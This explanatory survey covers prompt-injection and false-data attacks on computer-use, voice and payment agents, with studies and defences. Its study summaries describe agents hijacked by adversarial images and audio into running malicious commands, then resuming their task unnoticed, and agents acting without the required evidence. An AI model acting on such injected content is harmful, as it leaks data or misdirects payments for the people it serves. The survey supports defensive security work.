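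### From a model's output to a changed computer

Many studies examine only the model's output. Before that output can cause harm, software called an action parser must turn it into a click or a keystroke, and the computer must then carry out the command, which can still fail. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) followed attacks through all of these stages.

Researchers placed a picture on a web page that the agent would visit during a harmless task. They had calculated the picture's pixels to make the model produce a particular terminal command, a typed command to the operating system, though it contained no readable instruction. The commands had 15 different goals, such as copying a private key, altering a configuration file or stopping a service. The researchers tested every combination of these goals with two web pages, four harmless tasks and five models, 600 cases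 in all.

| Model | Model produced the command | Parser accepted the action | Computer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

No attack on UI-TARS did any damage, although it would rank as the most vulnerable of the five if only the model's output were measured. Across all the cases, attacks succeeded in the model's output about four times as often as they caused harm.

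Some of the loss in attack success occurred before the model responded, because Liu and colleagues developed the pictures on stored screenshots, and a live browser changes a picture slightly when it crops, compresses and displays it. Other attacks failed because the agents clicked in the wrong place, typed into the wrong window or kept inspecting the page without acting. Neither problem is a security measure, and a more competent agent might complete more of the attacks. However, the table shows no simple trend, since the smaller Qwen model was easier to exploit than the larger one.

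The test conditions also favored the attack. The researchers had full access to each model and made a separate picture for each one. In a control test, the picture worked in 11 of 12 attempts at its planned position but in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. All the harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, which an accounts-payable agent would rarely need to do.

In some successful attacks, the agent ran the malicious command and then went back to its task. The employee would have received the expected result, so no failure would have prompted an investigation.

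### Outside content on trusted sites

An attacker can target an agent by controlling only part of a website, such as the reviews, comments, product pictures and advertisements that outsiders supply and the site displays beside its own buttons. Two unrelated studies, both called *MIRAGE*, tested what an attacker can do with only this kind of content.

In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put misleading text into the parts of phone apps where users normally write, such as reviews and profiles. They made 1,111 altered screenshots from ten popular apps and asked five models for the next action. The models chose the attacker's action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases. Success rates varied far more with the attacker's goal than with the model. Text that encouraged the agent to wait or follow a link worked best, succeeding up to 88% of the time, while attempts to make it enter text rarely worked.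 The researchers attribute the low rate for text entry to the rarity of fillable fields in the screenshots rather than to resistance by the agents, so the result doesn't show that payment forms are safe.

Each test covered a single step, so the rates do not show whether the agent would have corrected itself or caused harm. Guo and colleagues also did not measure how often the models chose correctly on the unaltered screens, so the successful attacks they counted include some ordinary mistakes.

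A simple detector, a model that judged whether each screenshot was genuine, flagged 58.7% of the altered screenshots but also 36.5% of the clean ones. Filtering out unconvincing fakes would not help much either, because an altered screenshot's realism had almost no correlation with whether the attack succeeded.

*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on web agents in which the attacker controls a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly the size of an advertisement or a product picture. The researchers calculated an image for each of 163 tasks from real websites, with full access to the open models under attack. On the agent framework SeeAct, which first describes an action and then matches it to an element on the page, the attacks produced both the action and the element the attacker intended in 70.2% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. These rates are for the predicted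 next action. Most of Liu and colleagues' attacks failed after that point, so the two sets of results are compatible. Each image took about an hour to produce and could not be made this way for a model whose parameters are private.

### Developers' own figures for computer use

Developers differ in how much they publish about attacks through the screen. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in mid-2026. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 gave separate prompt injection results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, which covered only known attacks on connectors. Google had published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta had tested its open models on a general set of agent tasks.

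Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, are the natural comparison for the academic studies because they concern an agent with a graphical interface. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a result for browser agents running Claude Opus 5.

| Test | Agent | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveVPI | Small open-weight model with a defence | File requested, text typed or authorisation granted | About 92% |
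| AgentHijack | Five open models | Verified change to the computer | 20.3% |
| Mobile MIRAGE | Five models, one screenshot each | Attacker's action chosen | 23.0–30.2% |
| Web MIRAGE, on SeeAct | Four open models | Attacker's action and page element predicted | 70.2–97.2% |
| Anthropic, computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards | Attack got through on one attempt | 17.8% |
| Anthropic, computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards | Attack got through within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
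| Anthropic, computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards | Attack got through within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Anthropic, browser | Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software | Attack got through in any of 129 scenarios | 0% |

An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts are counted. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed (1 − 0.822^200 ≈ 100%). The reported figure is 78.6%, which suggests that attacks succeeded easily in some test cases, while in about a fifth every attempt failed. The average doesn't show which kind of case a company's own tasks resemble, which the company would want to know.

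The contrast between 92% and 0% has several possible causes. The models are very different, and weaker models tend to be easier to attack. In the general injection test that Schneier on Security quotes, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 30.4% and 43.9% for the less capable GPT-5.6 models Terra and Luna. But size alone may not help much. In the mobile study, the rate fell only from 28.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 23.0% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

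The attacks also differ. Anthropic has described its internal browser attacker as trying and combining many injection techniques already known to work. AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups resemble phishing. They contain no order that plainly conflicts with the user's request, and the agent has to judge whether a request to sign in is genuine. Training a model to ignore commands in outside material might do little to improve that judgement. Opus 5's zero on the browser test is weak evidence about this kind of deception until someone tests it or a similar model on pages with concealed destinations.

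Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use settings less often than the other models tested. This second finding concerns users who ask for harmful work, so it matters to a company whose employees can direct an agent through their own logged-in sessions. The September results no longer describe Anthropic's latest products, because the company released two more models in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

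## Speech and background sound as input

A microphone picks up any speech nearby, including a colleague at the next desk, a caller on a loudspeaker and a video playing in the background, whereas an attack in an image or on a web page only works once the user or the agent opens it. Software can also decode sounds that people cannot hear or understand. Companies often turn recordings into transcripts, which then enter business systems looking like ordinary text.

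Agents process speech in two ways. In a cascaded system, speech recognition software produces a transcript for a language model. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) points out that the recognition software transcribes malicious commands along with everything else. An audio-language model processes the sound directly. It can use information that a transcript loses, such as who is speaking, but it receives the user's spoken instructions and any recording it is asked to analyze through the same channel.

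Sound creates three separate threats, and researchers have tested some much more than others.

| Threat | Example in accounts payable | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Another voice or signal mixed into the user's speech | A nearby loudspeaker plays a command while a clerk is talking to the agent | Agents with tools, mostly in simulations. Some of the acoustic techniques come from research on older voice assistants |
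| An imitation of an authorised person's voice | A caller who sounds like the finance manager approves a payment | Voice authentication systems and human listeners, but not agents that make payments |
| Instructions spoken in a meeting that an agent later summarises | A supplier's remark on a recorded call becomes an action item | One demonstration with a note-taking tool, and separate tests of agents that receive altered transcripts |

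### Commands mixed into the user's speech

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the first threat with AudioAgentSecurity, a benchmark they published in July. Their attacker can play sounds near the user but cannot access the agent's internals or control what the user says. The malicious command has to compete with the user's own request, whereas earlier attacks on voice assistants typically assumed that nobody else was speaking.

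The researchers prepared 200 pairs of instructions, each with one harmless request and one malicious command. The pairs covered eight scenarios, including finance, office work, navigation and smart homes. They generated speech for both parts and disguised the malicious speech in ten ways, which gave 2,160 attack samples. They then tested 11 agents on mixtures of the two voices.

| Type of disguise | Number of patterns | Average success per pattern, all 11 agents | Success per pattern, Gemini 3 Pro |
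|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible to people | 2 | 70.55–81.55% | 86.5–92.0% |
| Audible but hard to make out | 5 | 5.77–75.50% | 16.0–91.0% |
| Clear speech that the user may not follow, such as a foreign language | 3 | 42.32–72.36% | 70.5–90.5% |

Across all ten patterns, the average success rate was highest against Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.10%, among the 11 agents. But an attacker would choose the most effective pattern, so the 92.0% for one of the inaudible attacks may be more relevant. Each command opened with a phrase meant to make it seem like a newer or more important instruction, and average success ranged from 19.72% to 60.79% depending on the phrase.

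Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest average, 26.95%, but it completed only 42% of the harmless requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its apparent resistance may simply reflect a weaker ability to follow spoken instructions. Under attack, Gemini 3 Pro completed the user's own request only 41% of the time, so users would often have had a sign that something was wrong.

The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with more than 50 simulated tools. Another language model read each agent's response and tool-call record and judged whether the agent had followed the malicious command. In one case the user asked to pay a water bill and the agent instead removed the limit on transactions, though no real account changed. Liu, Li and colleagues caution that the judging model can make mistakes and that a real product might not execute the same calls. Some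 simulated tools, such as one that corrupts all of the user's media files, are also unlikely to exist in a real product.

### Tests on a phone and with listeners

The researchers then played attacks through the air. At half a metre, mean success fell from 69% with the attacker's loudspeaker directly in front of the device to 28% with it at 90 degrees to the side. Foreign-language commands sometimes worked from as far as five metres, but the researchers reported only whether an attack succeeded at each distance, not how often.

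The researchers also attacked the Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with a built-in agent. While a user asked about the weather and a travel route, an injected command led the agent to text the attacker a link to the user's live location.

Liu, Li and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers from their laboratory, all aged 20 to 40 with normal hearing, to test whether people would notice the attacks. Each used the phone in 30 trials without knowing when or how an attack would occur. Participants rarely noticed the inaudible attacks, which succeeded about 60% of the time, but often noticed the distorted sounds. With dialects and similar speech, they tended to notice a voice without understanding its purpose.

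The inaudible attacks required a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic loudspeaker, which an attacker would have to bring close to the victim. An ordinary loudspeaker can play a command in a foreign language, and a voice that nobody understands may not arouse suspicion in a busy office.

### Separating the voices

Liu, Li and colleagues propose a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), which checks the sound before the agent receives it. CADV separates the recording into a main voice and a second track, then compares the two voices. If they seem to come from different people, it transcribes the second track to see whether it contains meaningful speech. It blocks the input only if the second track is loud enough, comes from a different speaker and contains something that could be a command. CADV does not need a stored sample of the user's voice.

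Its detection accuracy reached 96% at best. CADV reduced the average attack success rate across the ten patterns from 49.4% to 13.9%, but the most effective inaudible attack still succeeded 34% of the time.

CADV's false alarm rate depended on the background noise. The researchers added noise from six places to harmless requests, testing 200 requests for each place. CADV blocked none of the requests with noise from a public station and at most 1.5% with noise from a street, a bus or a park. It blocked 14% with cafeteria noise and 35% with noise from an office meeting. Blocking that many harmless requests would make an agent hard to use in a shared office. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful requests, but acknowledge that this also has a drawback.

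CADV assumes that the main voice belongs to the user, but it does not establish that this person is authorized to give the agent orders. An attacker could also replay or clone the user's voice, and the researchers have not yet tested CADV against either attack. On a recorded call with a supplier, the company expects two voices, so a second speaker does not indicate an attack.

### Commands hidden in a recording

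A user may also hand the agent a recording that an outsider has altered. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings of speech, music and other sounds so that the changes resembled natural room echo. Their attacker controlled only the recording and did not know what the user would ask about it. The researchers calculated the changes with full access to open models.

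Three of the 13 models tested could use tools, and these had functions for searching the web, downloading files, reading a calendar and sending email. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the target action. The hardest attack required the model to read the calendar and then email its contents to the attacker. It succeeded 59% of the time on Voxtral-Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

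Recordings that had worked on local models also caused commercial voice agents from Microsoft Azure and Mistral AI to make unauthorised tool calls. They succeeded 58% and 65% of the time on two agents closely related to the local models, and 41% of the time on a third agent with a different language model. The rates would probably be lower for recordings that had not been preselected in this way.

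Long recordings weakened the attack but did not stop it. In a test with the simpler goal of disrupting a model's ability to process the audio, the success rate fell from 97% for a one-minute recording to 58% for a ten-minute one. Altering a longer stretch of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%, so the length of a business call gives limited protection.

Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how closely the altered sound matched the original but did not test the recordings on human listeners. Asking a model to check its own answers caught only 28% of the attacks. A detector based on how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request caught 93%, but this fell to 69% after the attacker adapted.

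Plainly spoken commands seem much less effective. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), eleven phone agents resisted a spoken prompt injection in all 32 graded calls; one other call was not graded. The caller did not try to disguise the sound, so the result does not show how the agents would handle the altered recordings.

### From a meeting to a business system

A transcript omits the speaker's tone and voice, and sometimes does not identify the speaker. A transcription service can also send it without anyone deciding to. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that Alex Bilzerian, an engineer, said a transcription service had automatically emailed him the transcript of a meeting with investors. It included their conversation after he had left, in which they discussed their firm's failures.

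Participants can also tailor what they say to an AI notetaker. In *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, Evron and Schneier (2025) argue that people can get their version of events into an AI-written summary by repeating a point, raising it early or using phrases that match the summary's headings. They cite research on how models summarise text to support this, but they did not measure the effect in real meetings.

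Suppose that during a recorded call about a disputed invoice, a supplier describes a change of bank account as an agreed action item. The notetaker may copy this into its summary. When the accounts-payable agent later searches the company's files, it finds the supplier's claim in a document written by the company's own software. Evron and Schneier suggest labelling material by its provenance (where it came from and who could have altered it) and considering the speaker's role.

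An outsider may even be able to make a transcript include a sentence that nobody spoke. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) describes short sounds that resemble everyday noise but make speech recognition software add a chosen phrase to the transcript. Played through a loudspeaker, the sounds added the phrase in 91.5% of trials. In a test on Meetily, an open-source note-taking tool, one sound added a false statement that the next meeting had been cancelled, and the tool's summary repeated it.

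The attack has practical limits. In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker was at most 20 centimetres from the laptop that recorded the speech. Listeners rated the sounds between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for genuine background noise. In another demonstration, Zoom transcribed the same conversation without the added phrase. Liu, Innuganti and Yan take this as evidence that the sound is hard to notice, but it also suggests that the attack depends on the recognition model. A company could transcribe important calls with two unrelated models and have a person check any differences.

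Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, measured what agents do after they receive an altered transcript. The attacker tampers with the speech recognition model itself before a company starts using it. The model transcribes most people normally, but when one chosen person speaks, it adds an instruction to transfer $5,000 to the transcript. The instruction appeared in 96.9% of that person's transcripts. Agents running on GPT-4o and several Claude models made the transfer in a simulated bank up to 87.5% of the time.

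The agents received each transcript as a message from the user, which helps explain the high rate. A transcript that the agent retrieves as a document should have less influence, because it counts as tool output. The survey *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) bases its account of multi-step attacks largely on general studies of agents, so there is less direct evidence about what happens after a spoken remark enters a company's files.

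An attacker can also forge a transcript without making any sound. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a public hacking competition, describes an email containing an instruction disguised as an automatic transcript of a voice memo. Attacks that hid instructions in legitimate-looking material succeeded 3.4% of the time.

### Can a voice approve a payment?

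Voice recognition is convenient because users don't have to take any extra steps. *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) proposes checking a caller's pitch and tone against a stored voice profile in the background, which would remove the need for explicit security checks.

Voice cloning makes it risky to identify people by their voices. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites an experiment in which three seconds of audio were enough to produce an 85% match to a person's voice. It also cites evidence that people are barely better than chance at detecting short cloned clips. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), security testers have used readily available cloning tools to get past voice authentication at banks.

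A voice verification system with a low error rate in normal use can still be vulnerable to voice cloning. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a system tuned to accept the wrong speaker only 0.01% of the time, but an attacker designs a clone specifically to match the authorized speaker. None of this research measures how often a cloned voice would get an AI agent to release a payment.

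Phone agents may also help an impostor pass other checks by revealing which security detail was wrong, so the caller can correct it and try again. In *VAmoS Bench*, agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly when the caller tried to find this out.

Even perfect voice recognition would only identify the speaker. It would not tie an approval to a specific payment, so a manager's recorded "yes" to one payment could be replayed to approve another. If the agent asks for spoken confirmation, an attacker who can inject a command through the microphone may also be able to inject the answer.

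A familiar voice is not sufficient reason to make a payment, though a company can still stop one if the voice is unfamiliar. The manager could approve payments in a separate banking app that shows the payee, account number and amount. Calling a supplier on a known number to confirm new bank details also remains useful, because the clerk does not need to recognise the voice that answers.

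## False beliefs that unlock an action

Suppose a fraudster copies an invoice from one of a company's suppliers, changes only the account number and emails it to the company. The file contains no instruction to the agent. A clerk has asked the agent to pay this month's invoices, and the agent pays this one along with the rest. The money goes to the fraudster because the agent believed the account belonged to the supplier.

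Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, distinguish the false-precondition path from the instruction path, in which an agent obeys a planted instruction, such as a line hidden in a scan. A precondition is a fact that must hold before an action is permitted. On the false-precondition path, the agent still follows its user's request but believes something false that makes a forbidden action look permitted. AdaptiveVPI's fake sign-in notices worked in much the same way.

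### Why filters miss a false claim

A filter that searches incoming material for instructions finds nothing in the altered invoice, because a false account number looks just like a true one. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) argues that defences against hidden commands do not work against misleading information, and that agents need to check claims against other evidence, as automated fact-checking does.

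Filters that examine the agent's actions can fail too. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant is rated 3.9, a competitor is rated 4.5, and the attacker can edit only the descriptive tags in its own listing. A guardrail that reviews the agent's actions blocks the purchase if the tags contain a command to choose the attacker's restaurant, but allows it if they contain a claim that the restaurant's rating is 4.9, because the user asked for the highest-rated restaurant.

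In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that disguise false data as records an agent normally trusts. For example, they laid out the text of one email so that the model took part of it for a second email from a colleague. They tried 108 such attacks on an agent running on GPT-5.2, in simulated workplaces that included email and banking, and compared them with 935 ordinary instruction injections.

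| | Planted instructions | False data |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate with no added defence | 0.2% | 49.1% |
| Attacks detected by Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter for injected instructions | 326 of 935 | 0 of 108 |

A second defence used a model to judge whether each action served the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 false-data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person, but identified the false data as the reason for only one referral. GPT-5.2 is no longer a current model. Its training against planted instructions had clearly worked, but that training gave little protection against false data.

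A stricter design passes only plain values, such as dates or numbers, from an untrusted document to the model that chooses the actions, because such values cannot contain instructions. But *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), which proposes a defence of this kind, acknowledges that an attacker can still supply an incorrect value of the right type.

Requiring a person's approval may not stop such an attack either. The coding agents that Choi and colleagues attacked asked the user before running a command, but the reasons they displayed came from the false data.

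### Checking who may make a claim

PIPES, the defence that Kariyappa and colleagues propose, checks whether each part of a tool's output comes from a source allowed to provide that kind of information. For example, a restaurant may describe its food in its tags, but only the platform may state the restaurant's rating. In the tests, software removed any part that broke such a rule before the agent read the output.

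The attacker had up to ten attempts at each task and could read the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. Across six sets of tasks, PIPES reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% for an agent running on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, and from 21.6% to 1.1% for one running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents completed about as much of their normal work as they did without PIPES.

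PIPES does not establish whether a claim is true. A supplier is the expected source of the account number on its own invoice, so the software could accept a false number unless it also had the supplier file and ranked that file above the invoice.

### False beliefs without an attacker

A model may misread a 3 as an 8 in a blurred scan, or invent a value that appears nowhere in the document (a hallucination). Any payment based on that value then rests on a false belief that nobody planted. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes a payment using transaction details that speech recognition software made up. The payment looks legitimate in the tool-call log. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) adds that an early misreading carries over into later decisions in multi-step tasks.

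Agents also act without looking for the facts they need. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tested this in October with no attacker present. In 131 of its cases, the agent had to gather certain evidence and then take one action, such as refunding a duplicate charge. The study tested five models, each with two sets of software around it. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where the agent acted, depending on the configuration, it did so before it had the required evidence. With the developers' own software, the figure was 38.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 45.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

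The action was right in all of these cases, so an agent that skipped the check could still produce the correct result. A company that looked only at results would not notice the skipped checks until a case came up where the facts were different.

The agents could judge whether an action should go ahead. When Lin and colleagues described a proposed action and asked only whether to allow, block or defer it, Claude Opus 5 was right 97.7% of the time. Once an agent had the evidence, it nearly always carried out the action correctly.

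In a further test on 43 cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. Agents running on three other models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash) still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. Warning them that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. When the person making the request claimed to have already checked the missing record, the agents were, surprisingly, more cautious and acted in only 6 to 10 of the 43 cases.

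### The facts that decide a payment

Most errors an agent makes about an invoice do not matter. An agent that gets the colour of the logo wrong will still pay the right supplier. Zhang, Zheng and Yang define an action-critical predicate to identify the errors that do matter. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false. It is action-critical if reversing it would change the correct decision to allow the action, ask a person or block it, while the user's instruction and the company's rules stay the same.

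For the example invoice, the list might look like this. The last column depends on the company's policy.

| Fact | Where to check it | Decision if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk asked for this payment, and the sum is within the grant | The clerk's request and the terms of the grant | Ask |
| The payee is a supplier on file | Supplier file | Block |
| The account number belongs to that supplier | Supplier file | Block |
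| The company ordered and received the goods | Purchase order and delivery record | Ask |
| The amount and currency match the order | Purchase order | Ask |
| The company has not already paid the invoice | Ledger | Block |

The middle column does not include the invoice because it is only the sender's statement. The agent can use it to learn what the sender is asking for, but not to establish any of the six facts.

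Whether a fact belongs on the list also depends on the company's procedure. The phone number printed on the invoice doesn't affect the payment unless a clerk calls it to confirm new bank details. Then it becomes critical, because a fraudster may answer.

### How an evidence-carrying agent works

In May 2026 Zhang, Zheng and Yang proposed a design called evidence-carrying multimodal agents. The model still interprets the task and suggests actions, but nothing it writes counts as evidence. The process would work as follows for the invoice.

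1. The model reads the invoice and proposes a payment order with a payee, an account number and an amount. It may add that it has verified the account, but the software ignores this.
2. A schema, which is a fixed list for each type of action, sets out the facts that someone or something must establish first. For the payment, these would be the six facts in the table.
3. Separate checkers examine the original material and issue certificates. On a web page, one checker reads the page's code and another runs text recognition on the screenshot. A third reads the accessibility tree, the description of the page's elements that a browser supplies to screen readers for blind users. A certificate records a value, where the checker found it, how confident the checker is and how far the source can be trusted.
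4. A policy gate, which is software outside the model that follows fixed rules, compares the certificates with the list. It allows the action only if every fact has a certificate of the right type with enough confidence and trust. If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, it asks a person. If the evidence contradicts the action or a required source is missing, it blocks the action.
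5. The software records the proposal, the certificates and the decision, so that an investigator can later see which fact was wrong.

A certificate covers only the specific claim that was checked. The text recognition checker might certify with 93% confidence that the words "Pay Vendor A" appear on a page, and label them as untrusted. That does not establish that anyone should pay Vendor A. Similarly, a certificate that an invoice shows a certain account number does not establish whose account it is. A checker would have to look that up in the supplier file.

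The researchers wrote schemas for five actions: clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending a message and extracting data. They did not write one for payments, so a company would have to write its own and build checkers for its supplier file, purchase orders and ledger.

### How the errors add up

The design can fail in three ways. The schema may omit a critical fact, a fault in the software may let an action bypass the gate, or a checker may certify something false. Zhang, Zheng and Yang show that the chance of wrongly allowing an action is at most the sum of these risks:

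Pr(wrongly allowed) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

Here δ_schema is the chance that the schema omits a critical fact, δ_impl is the chance of a bypass, and ε_p is the chance that the checker for fact p certifies p without support. The sum covers only the facts that lack support.

Take the altered invoice, and suppose that two facts lack support: the account is not the supplier's, and the company never ordered the goods. Let the chance of a missing predicate be 0.5% and the chance of an implementation fault 0.1%. The account checker errs 1% of the time and the order checker 0.2%. These numbers are illustrative. The bound is

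0.5% + 0.1% + 1% + 0.2% = 1.8%

The sum is an upper limit even if the errors tend to occur together, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong can't exceed the total of their separate chances. It is also higher than it needs to be in this case, because the gate requires every certificate and so would allow the payment only if both checkers erred. The chance of that is at most 0.2%, which would lower the total to 0.8%.

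The first term may be the hardest to keep small. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to write schemas for 12 new tools, for which experts had listed 50 necessary predicates. The model produced 46% of them by strict matching, or 88% counting predicates that checked the same thing in different words. Automated attacks on the schemas and an expert review, which took less than a minute per tool, added the rest, though the experts' list could itself be incomplete. If a schema doesn't include a check for whether the company has already paid, a duplicate invoice will get through every time, however good the checkers are.

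### When two checkers agree

A company can reduce a checker's error rate by having a second checker examine the same fact and requiring both to accept it. If each wrongly accepts a false fact 2% of the time and their errors are independent, both will do so with a probability of

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%

If two checkers each have a 2% error rate and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.04% of inputs, which is 50 times better than one checker. Independence is plausible when the errors come from blurred scans and software faults, but it fails when one attacker controls everything the checkers examine. For example, if one checker processes the picture of a web page and the other processes its text, an attacker who wrote the page can put the same false statement in both. If whatever causes an error in one checker also causes an error in the other, the joint error rate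 is 2% again, and the second checker adds nothing. The rate may be far higher than 2%, because that figure describes typical inputs and an attacker looks for inputs on which the checkers fail.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang tested attacks on two channels at once. When the accessibility tree and text recognition checkers lacked protection against the tricks used, all 100 joint attacks passed the gate, so combining two weak checkers did not make a strong one. Each trick already got past its own checker every time, so a 100% success rate would be expected even if the checkers' errors were independent. After the researchers strengthened the checkers, none of 300 joint attacks passed.

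Agreement between modalities is good evidence only if different parties control them. The page image and the text layer of a PDF invoice both come from the sender, so their agreement proves little. An email that confirms the new account number adds little if the fraudster could also have sent it. The supplier file is much better evidence, because the company created it before the invoice arrived and the sender cannot edit it. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests agents with forged interface content, similarly suggests checking what the screen shows against the user's task and the application's underlying state. For example, an agent can check a notice that a payment has failed against the bank's record of the payment, which a forged notice does not change.

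Agents may also mistake confident wording for evidence. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) reports that agents rejected true claims written in cautious scientific language twice as often as true claims stated confidently.

Conflict between modalities is often more informative than agreement. If the picture shows one account number and the text layer another, either someone has tampered with the file or the software has misread it, and the agent shouldn't pay in either case. The evidence-carrying design also treats conflict as a reason to stop. For facts about where something came from, its gate needs at least one certificate from a trusted source, and a single report of an untrusted source is enough to block the action. The drawback is that one faulty checker can hold up a genuine invoice.

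### What the tests found

Zhang, Zheng and Yang first examined how often false beliefs led to actions. In 500 tasks from existing benchmarks, they found that the model made 1,103 action-critical claims without trusted support.

| System | Unsupported claims that reached unsafe execution |
|---|---|
| No defence | 1,103 (100%) |
| Warnings in the prompt | 547 (49.6%) |
| Evidence-carrying agent | 0 |

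The 100% follows from the set-up, because the undefended system executed whatever the model proposed. The 49.6% is more informative because it means written warnings stopped only about half of the unsupported claims. The researchers worked from recorded proposals and labelled the claims by a fixed set of rules, without a second human reviewer. When Claude Opus 4.7 checked a sample of 150, it agreed that 143 were action-critical.

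On a larger set of recorded tasks, warnings in the prompt failed to prevent 50.96% of unsafe actions when the attack used a planted instruction and 85.70% when it did not. This fits the argument that false beliefs are harder to filter. However, all 1,000 tasks without a planted instruction came from a single benchmark, which may explain some of the difference.

The next table separates tests in which checkers had to read real content from one that assumed perfect certificates. The upper bound is the highest true failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

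| Test | Certificates | Unsafe actions allowed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 constructed tasks | Issued by the checkers | 0 of 140 | 2.67% |
| 120 browser tasks | Issued by the checkers | 0 of 85 | 4.3% |
| 7,488 recorded tasks | Assumed to be correct | 0 of 4,805 | 0.08% |

The denominators count only unsafe tasks, because the harmless ones gave the system no chance to fail. With no failures in n unsafe tasks, the bound is 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84), which gives 2.67% for 140 tasks. Using all 200 tasks would have understated it as 1.9%.

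The 0.08% figure is the most impressive, but it is the weakest evidence because a gate that blocks everything without a certificate cannot make a mistake if the certificates are always right. The test confirms that the gate follows its rules, but it does not measure whether a checker can read a scanned invoice. The first two tests do address this, though the researchers built the tasks themselves.

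The system completed all 60 harmless constructed tasks. In the browser, it allowed 30 of 35 harmless tasks and referred the other five to the user because it could not verify the web addresses they would open.

The gate let through 40% of the constructed attacks that relied on a false belief when it used only one checker, and none when it used all three.

The researchers also attacked the checkers directly. At first, 15% of 1,500 attacks passed the gate. One used characters that look like ordinary letters to make text recognition misread them. After four repairs, none of 1,700 attacks passed (the upper bound on the pass rate was 0.22%), but when the researchers removed the repair for lookalike characters, all 100 lookalike attacks succeeded again. The repairs addressed attacks the researchers had already thought of, so the bound does not cover new kinds of attack.

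Asking a language model to judge each action worked much worse. A GPT-5.4 judge allowed 99.25% of the unsafe actions. The best of four improved versions still allowed 79.27%, and it allowed only 71% of the harmless tasks. Newer models might do better, but a judge that reads the same false statement as the agent can be misled by it too.

The gate can't correct a false record in a trusted source. If a fraudster has persuaded an employee to change the bank details in the supplier file, the account checker will certify the fraudster's account number, and the gate will allow the payment. The company's best chance to prevent this is to confirm new details with the supplier before anyone changes the file.

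## How access to many systems turns influence into harm

A supplier has no login for the company's contract store, but the accounts-payable agent does because it compares invoices with agreed prices. A supplier who wants to read a rival's contract can therefore hide an instruction in an invoice. If the model follows the instruction, the agent opens the contract with its own credentials and emails it to the supplier.

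The agent is then a confused deputy, using its own access for a supplier who has none. The contract store lets the agent read the contracts and the mail server lets it send the email, because neither system's access check includes the invoice that prompted the requests. The log may look normal too, since the agent reads contracts and writes to suppliers every week.

### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison named the combination that makes this kind of theft possible. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities:

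- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which includes images as well as text
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

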